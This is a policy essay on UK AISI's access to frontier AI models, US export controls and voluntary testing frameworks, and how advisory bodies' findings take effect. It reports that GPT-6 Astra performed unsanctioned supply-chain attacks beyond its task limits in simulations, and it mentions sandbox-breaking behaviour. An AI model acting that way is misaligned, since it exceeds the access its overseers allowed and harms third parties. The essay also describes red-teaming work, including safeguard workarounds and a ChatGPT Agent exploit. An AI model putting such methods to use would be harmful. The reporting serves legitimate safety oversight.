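At Britain's Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023, leading developers voluntarily agreed to let AISI test models before release. By May 2024, Politico had reported that AISI could not get access to some of them. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the Commons science committee said this would undermine the institute's work if true. The committee asked ministers to name any developer that had refused access and give its reasons. Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry whether AISI had tested all the models that companies had promised, and got no reply.

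The committee could describe the Bletchley understanding only as a "reported agreement". Without settled terms on which models a developer must share and how long before release, a company could share one model late, withhold the next and still claim to be cooperating. Sixteen companies signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul that May, but these mostly concerned how the companies would assess and limit risks themselves.

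By April 2026 the arrangement was working much better. Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix weaknesses in their own software. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* explains that this was useful beyond Britain because other governments don't want to depend on a company's own claims or on classified American assessments.

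Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House reportedly objected. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, attributes the objection to security concerns and to a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many companies without hindering the government's own use. An ally's access can therefore suffer simply because computing power is scarce.

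### The June directive

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June covered only foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. Legal commentators thought this was the first time export controls had restricted a live AI service, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Earlier controls had applied to more tangible products, such as advanced processors.

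The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes 18 days of private negotiation. The department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the letter, the original security concern turned out to be a narrow jailbreak finding.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told officials in three phone calls that the flaw did not let anyone use the model without its safeguards.

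Four days after the directive, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That access did not exempt AISI from the directive, whose wording covered foreign government testers as well as ordinary customers. On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons business committee, said in a question to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". Narayan answered about computer chips and did not dispute the point (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). AISI had Mythos 5 again by 25 July, when it began the tests in which one of the model's agents attacked a real software project.

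The White House also began to intervene before models were released. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI limited the launch the next day. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later reported that developers would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners, although a White House official said that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

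### The American framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI, the civilian body that had tested models since 2024, therefore had no leading role in designing the framework. A May draft had not included Commerce in the consultation, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to run the oversight, objected to burying it "inside the national security apparatus", as Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

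A developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The developer can also ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive it next. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that a developer may release its model before the government finishes testing.

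The order of access matters as much to AISI as its length. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", rather than before public launch. The executive order leaves open whether a foreign testing institute can be a trusted partner. Suppose it can, and the US government uses its full 30 days. AISI then gets ten days with a model that is ready 40 days before launch, but none with a model that is ready only 30 days before, even though nobody has decided to exclude it.

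A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Unnamed people familiar with a meeting between officials and developers said the government would review only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and not models that anyone can download (GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*). This would exclude the models that are hardest to withdraw if a test finds a problem after release.

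The White House did not publish the text. In September, CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose whether a company had taken part. A freedom of information lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages that month, but Marcus found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with the non-profit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). British ministers cannot know what rules govern AISI's place in the queue unless Washington has shown them the text privately.

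American testing has also become less useful to outsiders. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research since being renamed and has no permanent leader. So other governments could not easily replace a lost AISI evaluation with an American one.

### Mythos 5.1 and the October reversal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist.

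AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that Anthropic described the model as available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic gave no public reason for the restriction. AISI had not lost all access to new models, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

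On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Politico then reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes an unnamed senior American official, who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". According to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, an unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. AISI's spokesperson said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

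The American official's account is compatible with AISI's early access to Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company submitted Astra for the American review, and AISI could have tested it afterwards. If so, the policy put the American review first without excluding AISI.

The request less clearly explains what happened with Mythos 5.1, though LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats it as the cause. The press reported the request at least three weeks after that model came out, and the reports don't show when the White House first made it.

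On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its policy after he lobbied for the change. NDTV Profit reported that Narayan also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The only model Narayan named came from Google, which the reported request did not mention, so his speech was weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing their models again.

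In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested judging AISI's exclusion by Anthropic's next launch. AISI reportedly did not test Opus 5.5 before its release. But in November, it tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

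| Episode | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MPs asked ministers to name any developer that had refused access | AISI could not get some of the models that developers had promised |
| June directive | Commerce barred foreign access, and Anthropic disabled both models | How the phone calls between Amodei and officials went |
| Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director and Anthropic said that only American organisations had it | British officials feared a wider protectionist shift |
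| September request | AISI said that it still worked closely with Washington and both developers | The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models |
| October restoration | Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including one from Google | The White House reversed its policy after he lobbied for it |

### Why developers grant or refuse access

AISI gives developers expert testing for free. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 exclusion that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. AISI's approval also has some value for a developer's reputation, especially with customers who worry about security.

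Developers may soon have another source of both. At the end of September several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to outside checks on their safeguards but doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). After a meeting on 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A company that chooses its own auditor needs AISI less, except perhaps for questions that require secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers.

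A developer may also share its models hoping to show ministers that they don't need to legislate. It has this motive only if it thinks a law is reasonably likely, and by September 2026 British governments had been talking about a bill for two years without introducing one. That month the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wrote the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), in response to the Hugging Face breach, and it did not mention Mythos 5.1.

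The power to punish can make developers more reluctant to share their models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that they hesitate to give models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. ENISA, which mainly advises, did get Mythos 5, but only after months of talks. This gives some support to the argument for advisory bodies, though lacking enforcement powers was not enough to secure prompt access.

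Timing is a simpler reason to refuse access. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the same day in September, and a company in that position has little desire to wait for a foreign institute to finish its tests.

None of these motives explains the events of autumn 2026 very well. AISI had lost no expertise between April and September, and British legislation was no closer or further away, but American policy had changed a great deal. Access then returned after talks with Washington, without any new British law. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already concluded in July that the US government was regulating powerful AI in a way it had previously indicated it would not. RUSI adds that a company the US government has just designated a supply chain risk, as Anthropic was earlier that year, is badly placed to refuse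 a "voluntary" request.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, which American policy explains more easily than distrust of AISI. Distrust is still a possible explanation, because AISI's tests of Mythos 5 had gone wrong in late July and Anthropic might have wanted a pause before trusting the institute with the next model.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects access to get worse because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The November tests are only weak evidence against his forecast because they show cooperation on a single launch.

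### What a British law could have done

After the Mythos 5.1 exclusion, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A legal right to access each model would mean AISI did not have to depend on developers' goodwill, and it would make any refusal visible. Whether such a right would have preserved AISI's access depends on why AISI lost it.

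A law would probably have helped in 2024, if the reports were right that some developers had not kept their promise. The US government was not telling them to refuse, and they had customers and staff in Britain whom a court could reach.

A British legal power to compel access would have made almost no difference in June 2026. Anthropic could not have obeyed a British order to share Fable without breaking American export controls, and deliberately breaking those controls can be a crime. Most of its executives, staff and offices are within reach of American courts. Britain could have fined the company, but that would not have secured access to the model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has more legal power over it, but Google is an American company and Washington could restrict its models too.

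A statute could require testing before a developer offers a model in Britain, much as product safety rules apply to goods on sale. Such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer it in Britain. Parliament could close this gap by covering every frontier model made by a company that does any business in the country. But Britain would then be claiming a right to inspect products that no British customer can buy, which the US government would probably resent.

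A law is most likely to work against an informal request like the one reported in September. A developer with a British legal duty could tell the White House that it had no choice, which it could not say under a voluntary agreement. The size of the penalty would also matter. A fine of 3% of annual turnover, the EU AI Act's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models, equals about 11 days of sales. That might outweigh an informal request, but not the threat of another directive like June's, which cut off all users of Anthropic's two newest models for up to 18 days and could have lasted much longer.

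RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate general-purpose models under published articles of the AI Act, whereas the American threshold for early access is classified. ENISA's difficulty in getting Mythos is weak evidence about those powers, because ENISA doesn't hold them. Nobody has yet seen how a developer responds when the AI Office demands a model that the US government has told the developer to withhold.

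### An agreement with Washington

The University of Surrey's Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This approach addresses the US government, the actor that mattered most in 2026. It could promise AISI that the Commerce Department would not interfere with Anthropic's models, which Anthropic could not promise itself.

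A useful agreement would let American agencies test first, then guarantee AISI a minimum number of days before public release. It could also exempt AISI's staff from export controls and require notice before any suspension. In return, Britain could offer the work of a much larger institute, which would give Washington tests it doesn't currently fund.

A president who agrees to voluntary access can also abandon it. An informal agreement would be easy to end, while a treaty would be slow to negotiate and might still allow exceptions for national security, the reason the United States gave in June. When reporters asked Narayan how durable the October arrangement was, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

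Agreements with other allies are easier to reach but cannot give AISI access to a model it lacks. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* describes AISI's agreement with its Australian counterpart. The two can compare methods and findings, but neither country is home to the leading developers, so neither can guarantee the other access to the next Claude or GPT.

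### Bargaining with the British market

Britain could also require developers to give AISI access to their models in return for being able to sell to British customers, win public contracts or use data centre sites. Ministers already think about bargaining power over AI in general terms. In July Narayan described a "ladder of strategic leverage" to MPs: secure enough of the foreign technology that Britain needs, buy it from several suppliers, then develop British products in a few areas where other countries will want them. He was talking mainly about chips, but the same reasoning applies to model access, because a developer is more likely to listen to a customer that can buy from someone else.

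Britain would find it hard to go elsewhere now. It hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Excluding a model would also hurt British companies first, because defenders use models like Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers do, and attackers would ignore the ban. Models that anyone can download are a partial substitute, but many of the best are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Washington could ask its allies to stop using them.

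Several countries acting together would have more influence. The Oxford researchers propose that Britain join Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in developing advanced models through a consortium like Airbus. If it succeeded, AISI would have a frontier developer that no single foreign government could silence. The project would take years and a lot of money, and the partners would have to agree on who tests the models.

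The threat of such projects may be useful sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation, where the possibility of the United States denying its GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. American officials who want allies to keep buying American AI therefore have a commercial reason not to cut them off without explanation, though they did so in June.

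While Britain depends on the goodwill of others for access, it could at least record publicly when access fails. In 2024 MPs asked ministers to list the models that AISI had tested and name any developer that had refused access. Ministers could keep such a list up to date, showing for each major launch whether AISI had the model before release and for how many days. The public could then learn of failures without a leak to the Financial Times. Ministers may fear that naming a developer, or the White House, would make the next negotiation harder, which could be why they said so little in September.

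## How advice takes effect without orders

When AISI finds a weakness in a model, others have to act on it. The developer can fix the model, or AISI can publish the finding so that possible victims can protect themselves. Regulators and standards bodies can add the lesson to their rules, buyers and insurers can make it a condition of doing business, and ministers can act on it directly.

It is usually easier to show that a change came after the advice than that the advice caused it. Causation is clearest when whoever made the change credits the adviser.

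| Route | Case | Time from advice to change | How clear the adviser's part is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private repair | Two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | One business day | Very clear, because OpenAI credits CAISI |
| Publication | AISI's Zero Energy test, December 2026 | Immediate for new official advice, unknown for companies | Clear for the advice, unknown for what companies did |
| Regulators and standards | The NCSC's AI guidelines, 2023 | Just over two years | Clear, because the later documents build on the guidelines |
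| Purchasing and insurance | Cyber Essentials, 2014 | Months | Clear for the purchasing rule, less so for its effect on security |
| Ministers | AISI's letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026 | One day | Hard to separate from plans that ministers already had |

### Repairs by the developer

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

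AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025 its testers tried to get past the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again, and the two met roughly weekly until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain its filters or correct how it enforced its rules. AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. OpenAI did not publish how long each repair took.

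Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, describes similar work on the filters that protect Claude. The two institutes found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them. After one finding, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that attack. When it published the account, Anthropic was still using the most recent finding to make improvements. The account gives no repair times.

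The adviser's contribution is easier to show here than on any other route. Both developers credit the institutes, and NIST attributes the improvements to CAISI's work. But everyone involved benefits from reporting success, and the companies chose which findings to describe. Outsiders cannot tell how many findings the companies decided not to act on. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, so it might have found some of the weaknesses without AISI.

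AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The report also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so stronger safeguards seem to come from deliberate work on them and not simply from better models. This is consistent with the institutes' advice having helped, but it doesn't show how much of the 40-fold increase was due to them.

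The comparison also covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some other recent models, and AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

The results from 2026 are less encouraging. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the company's strongest safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a way around the protections against malicious cyber requests, and that this workaround succeeded on every such request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours for cyberattacks and seven for biology are not directly comparable, but they are not evidence that safeguards had become dramatically harder to beat. The missing final test is a more important difference from 2025,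 when AISI could credibly say that OpenAI's biological safeguards had improved because it had attacked each new version.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that private repair works best before launch. Private repair barely works for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot patch copies on other people's computers and users can cheaply remove the protections. A finding about one of these models is mostly useful to the people who have to defend themselves against it.

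### Publishing a finding so others can prepare

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

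When the results were published, the NCSC, which had helped review the network's design, advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The test therefore led directly to new official guidance.

The guidance may have little effect. Organisations don't have to tell the NCSC whether they followed its advice. The NCSC could get some idea by asking a sample of them in the spring whether they had redone their risk assessments and what they had changed. Even then, a company might have acted because of the cyberattack that took some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline in late November, rather than because of AISI's test.

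Readers could also draw too strong a conclusion from a result like this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats from AISI. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. These caveats are useful to a security specialist, but a company director who sees only the headline may replace the wrong system.

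A similar sequence had occurred in April, when AISI published its results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That month two ministers wrote to business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). The timing suggests that AISI's results contributed to the letter, but the ministers could have reached the same view from the intelligence agencies or from Anthropic's own announcement.

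### From guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines give advice on each stage of an AI system's life, from design and development to deployment and operation. For example, they advise developers to check the security of software and data from suppliers.

The technology ministry based a draft code of practice on the guidelines and asked for comments on it in May 2024. It published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code has 13 principles and adds a final stage for safely disposing of old models and data. The ministry then took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026.

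This route is the easiest to trace on paper. The ministry acknowledged drawing on the guidelines, and ETSI kept the code's 13 principles in its standard. It is much harder to find out what developers have done differently as a result, because the guidelines, the code and the standard are all voluntary, and a large developer may have followed most of the advice before anybody wrote it down.

A British precedent shows how such a standard can become binding. In 2018 the government published a code, written with the NCSC, for the security of internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and baby monitors. ETSI turned the code into a standard. Parliament passed a law in 2022, and since April 2024 it has been illegal to sell such products in Britain with an easily guessed default password. A regulator can fine companies that break the rules up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover,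 whichever is higher. Only three requirements from the code's 13 guidelines became compulsory, about six years after it was published.

The main drawback for AI is that turning advice into a standard is slow. It took about 26 months to get from the 2023 guidelines to EN 304 223. In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete by itself was doubling roughly every eight months, which would be more than an eightfold increase over those 26 months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A standard can still contain lasting advice, such as keeping track of who has access to a model, but a list of current attacks would soon be out of date.

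AISI has begun to work in the same way. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers but hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards. Regulators can use AISI's findings before any such standards exist. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords in January that the findings would inform the work of existing regulators. But a regulator can be informed by a finding without acting on it, and ministers have not published a list of regulatory decisions that AISI changed.

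### Conditions set by buyers and insurers

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for organisations that have five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The government launched it in 2014 with help from GCHQ's security arm, and the NCSC now oversees it. No law requires suppliers to follow the scheme's advice, but since October 2014 they have needed the certificate to win certain central government contracts, such as those that involve handling sensitive personal data.

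Insurers use the certificate too. A British organisation with a turnover below £20 million that certifies its whole business can get £25,000 of cyber insurance cover at no extra cost. The government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference must come from the sort of organisation that applies, since applicants are probably more careful in other ways. The purchasing rule clearly follows the security agency's advice, but nobody has run an experiment to show how many attacks the rule prevented.

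Nothing quite like this exists for frontier models. AISI's founding document rules out certifying an AI system as safe, and a certificate would be difficult to keep current for a product that changes every few weeks. A government department could instead refuse to buy a model until the developer had answered AISI's findings about it. An insurer could set the same condition for cover, but the developer would have to let the insurer see what AISI had found, which would give the developer another reason to worry about what it shared with AISI.

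### The letter of November 2026

In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned about the limits of current safety techniques and said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also thought that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months.

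Burnham announced several measures when he described the letter to MPs on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wants governments to agree that humans must keep control of AI, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

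The letter seems unlikely to have caused all of this, given the dates. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. Two months earlier, in a speech at the United Nations, he had committed Britain to working towards standards for the most capable AI systems. Governments rarely set up a cabinet committee and a G20 programme at short notice, so the letter probably gave him public support for a decision he had largely made. AISI may have had more influence on that decision through the conversations that preceded the letter, which are not public.

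Other measures announced that day had a different cause. Burnham ordered a rapid review of government departments' cyber defences after the attack on the work and pensions department, which he believed AI tools had enabled.

That Monday, Anthropic also announced that it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to the Associated Press. Nothing published so far connects the delay to the letter. Burnham's conversation with Anthropic's chief executive two days earlier could have contributed, but so could the company's own tests.

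The advice persuaded Prime Minister Burnham, or at least suited him, but he then had to persuade others. He asked the developers to be transparent and offered them independent testing by AISI, without ordering them to do anything. The international part of his plan needs support from President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### The NTSB's recommendations

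The NTSB relies on publishing both its recommendations and how recipients respond to them. Each recommendation has a number and a named recipient. When the recipient replies, the Board decides whether the response is acceptable and records its decision in a public database. It can keep a recommendation open while the recipient works on it, or close it as a success or a failure.

The Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have acted acceptably on a little over 80% of them. That is a high rate for voluntary advice, but it gives equal weight to a new warning label and a redesigned fuel tank, and the Board could raise it by recommending only what the industry was ready to accept. The remaining recommendations may therefore matter more than their share of the total suggests.

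One of the longest delays involved train control. After a head-on collision in Connecticut in 1969, the Board called for technology that would automatically stop a train when its driver missed a signal. Railways objected to the cost, and the regulator did not require it. In September 2008 a driver who had been sending text messages passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and the collision killed 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed a law requiring the technology on many main lines. Railways finished installing it at the end of 2020, after Congress extended the deadline. The Board counts more than 150 accidents since 1969 that the technology could have prevented, which killed about 300 people.

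The recommendation was still useful, because when Congress finally wanted to act, it had a tested proposal and nearly 40 years of evidence for it. But the advice took effect only because Congress ordered it, after the kind of accident the advice was meant to prevent.

A refused recommendation can also be a bad one. The Board has long wanted every child under two to have a separate seat and restraint on aircraft instead of sitting on a parent's lap. In 2005 the FAA formally declined to require this. It argued that many families would drive if they had to buy another ticket, and that more children would die on the roads than the rule would save in the air. The FAA may be wrong about how many families would drive, but its objection is serious. An adviser that looks only at aircraft can easily miss the deaths its recommendation would cause on the roads.

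### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents as the NTSB investigates crashes. Its members came from government and private security companies. Unlike the NTSB, it could not compel anyone to provide evidence. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

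The US Cyber Safety Review Board published its best-known report in April 2024, about a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had used a stolen Microsoft digital key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the American Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture "inadequate". It made 25 recommendations, some to Microsoft and others to cloud companies in general or to the government.

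Microsoft cooperated with the review, and the Board's questions led it to correct a public statement that it would otherwise have corrected later or never. In September 2023 Microsoft had published an account of how the hackers probably obtained the key. It later realised it had no evidence for an important part of that account, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

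The report changed what Microsoft did, at least for a while. In May 2024 the company expanded a security programme to include the Board's recommendations and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the report identified and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft had started the programme five months before the report, so the Board can take credit only for its expansion.

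It is less certain whether customers became safer. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patch failed to fix them fully. The victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The breach suggests that promising to follow 16 recommendations is easier than changing how a very large company writes software, though one failure doesn't prove that the reforms achieved nothing.

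By then the Board had no members. In January 2025 the new administration had ended all memberships of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, saying this would stop the misuse of resources. The Board was investigating Chinese hackers' intrusions into American telephone companies and never finished the review. It had not returned when Australia set up its own version in 2026, and there is no public sign that it has resumed work since.

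Microsoft's cooperation may be hard to reproduce. The company sells a great deal to the federal government, the victims included a cabinet secretary, and the intrusion was already public. A developer with few government customers and an incident unknown to the public would have much less reason to cooperate with a board that could not compel it to.

### Testing without a veto

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used simulations to test whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of its task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released the model, and AISI published the finding on 28 September.

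The release may well have been reasonable. AISI had switched off filters designed to block such behaviour, and there is no public evidence that it advised OpenAI to wait. If it had, OpenAI could still have released the model. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model as a separate gap from the one in access.

A test that does not stop a release can also make it look safer than it is. Earlier in September, journalists asked the government about reports that Anthropic was withholding a model from AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The statement was true, but a listener would naturally find it reassuring and could not have known that the tests had found the model more inclined to unauthorised attacks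 than its predecessors.

AISI could reduce this risk by publishing a few sentences on the day of each launch, naming the version it tested and its most serious finding. If security concerns prevented that, the government could at least avoid citing the test as reassurance. Developers might object to bad news on launch day, and some would probably respond by sharing their models later or less willingly.

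The third weakness is that developers don't have to reply to findings. OpenAI described its response to AISI's 2025 reports voluntarily. A developer that disagreed with a finding, or agreed but had no time to fix the problem, could choose not to reply, and AISI would have no record of a refusal to show a minister.

### A duty to respond or explain

A *respond or explain* duty requires the recipient of a recommendation to reply in writing by a deadline and give reasons for anything it refuses to do. The Transportation Secretary, for example, must reply to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days and say whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of it. The reply, which is public, must include a timetable for whatever the department accepts and detailed reasons for whatever it rejects. Airlines and manufacturers also receive recommendations but have no such duty.

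The duty makes refusal visible and lets others check the reasons for it, though it doesn't make anybody agree with the adviser. A researcher who doubts the FAA's argument about lap children can examine its estimate of how many families would drive, which wouldn't be available if the FAA had said nothing.

Britain already has several duties of this kind. The Climate Change Committee advises on how fast the country should cut its emissions, and ministers who set a different limit from the one it recommends must publish their reasons. Ministers adopted the recommended level for each of the first six limits. But the committee has complained for years that governments lack adequate plans to meet them, which suggests that accepting advice in writing can be easier than acting on it.

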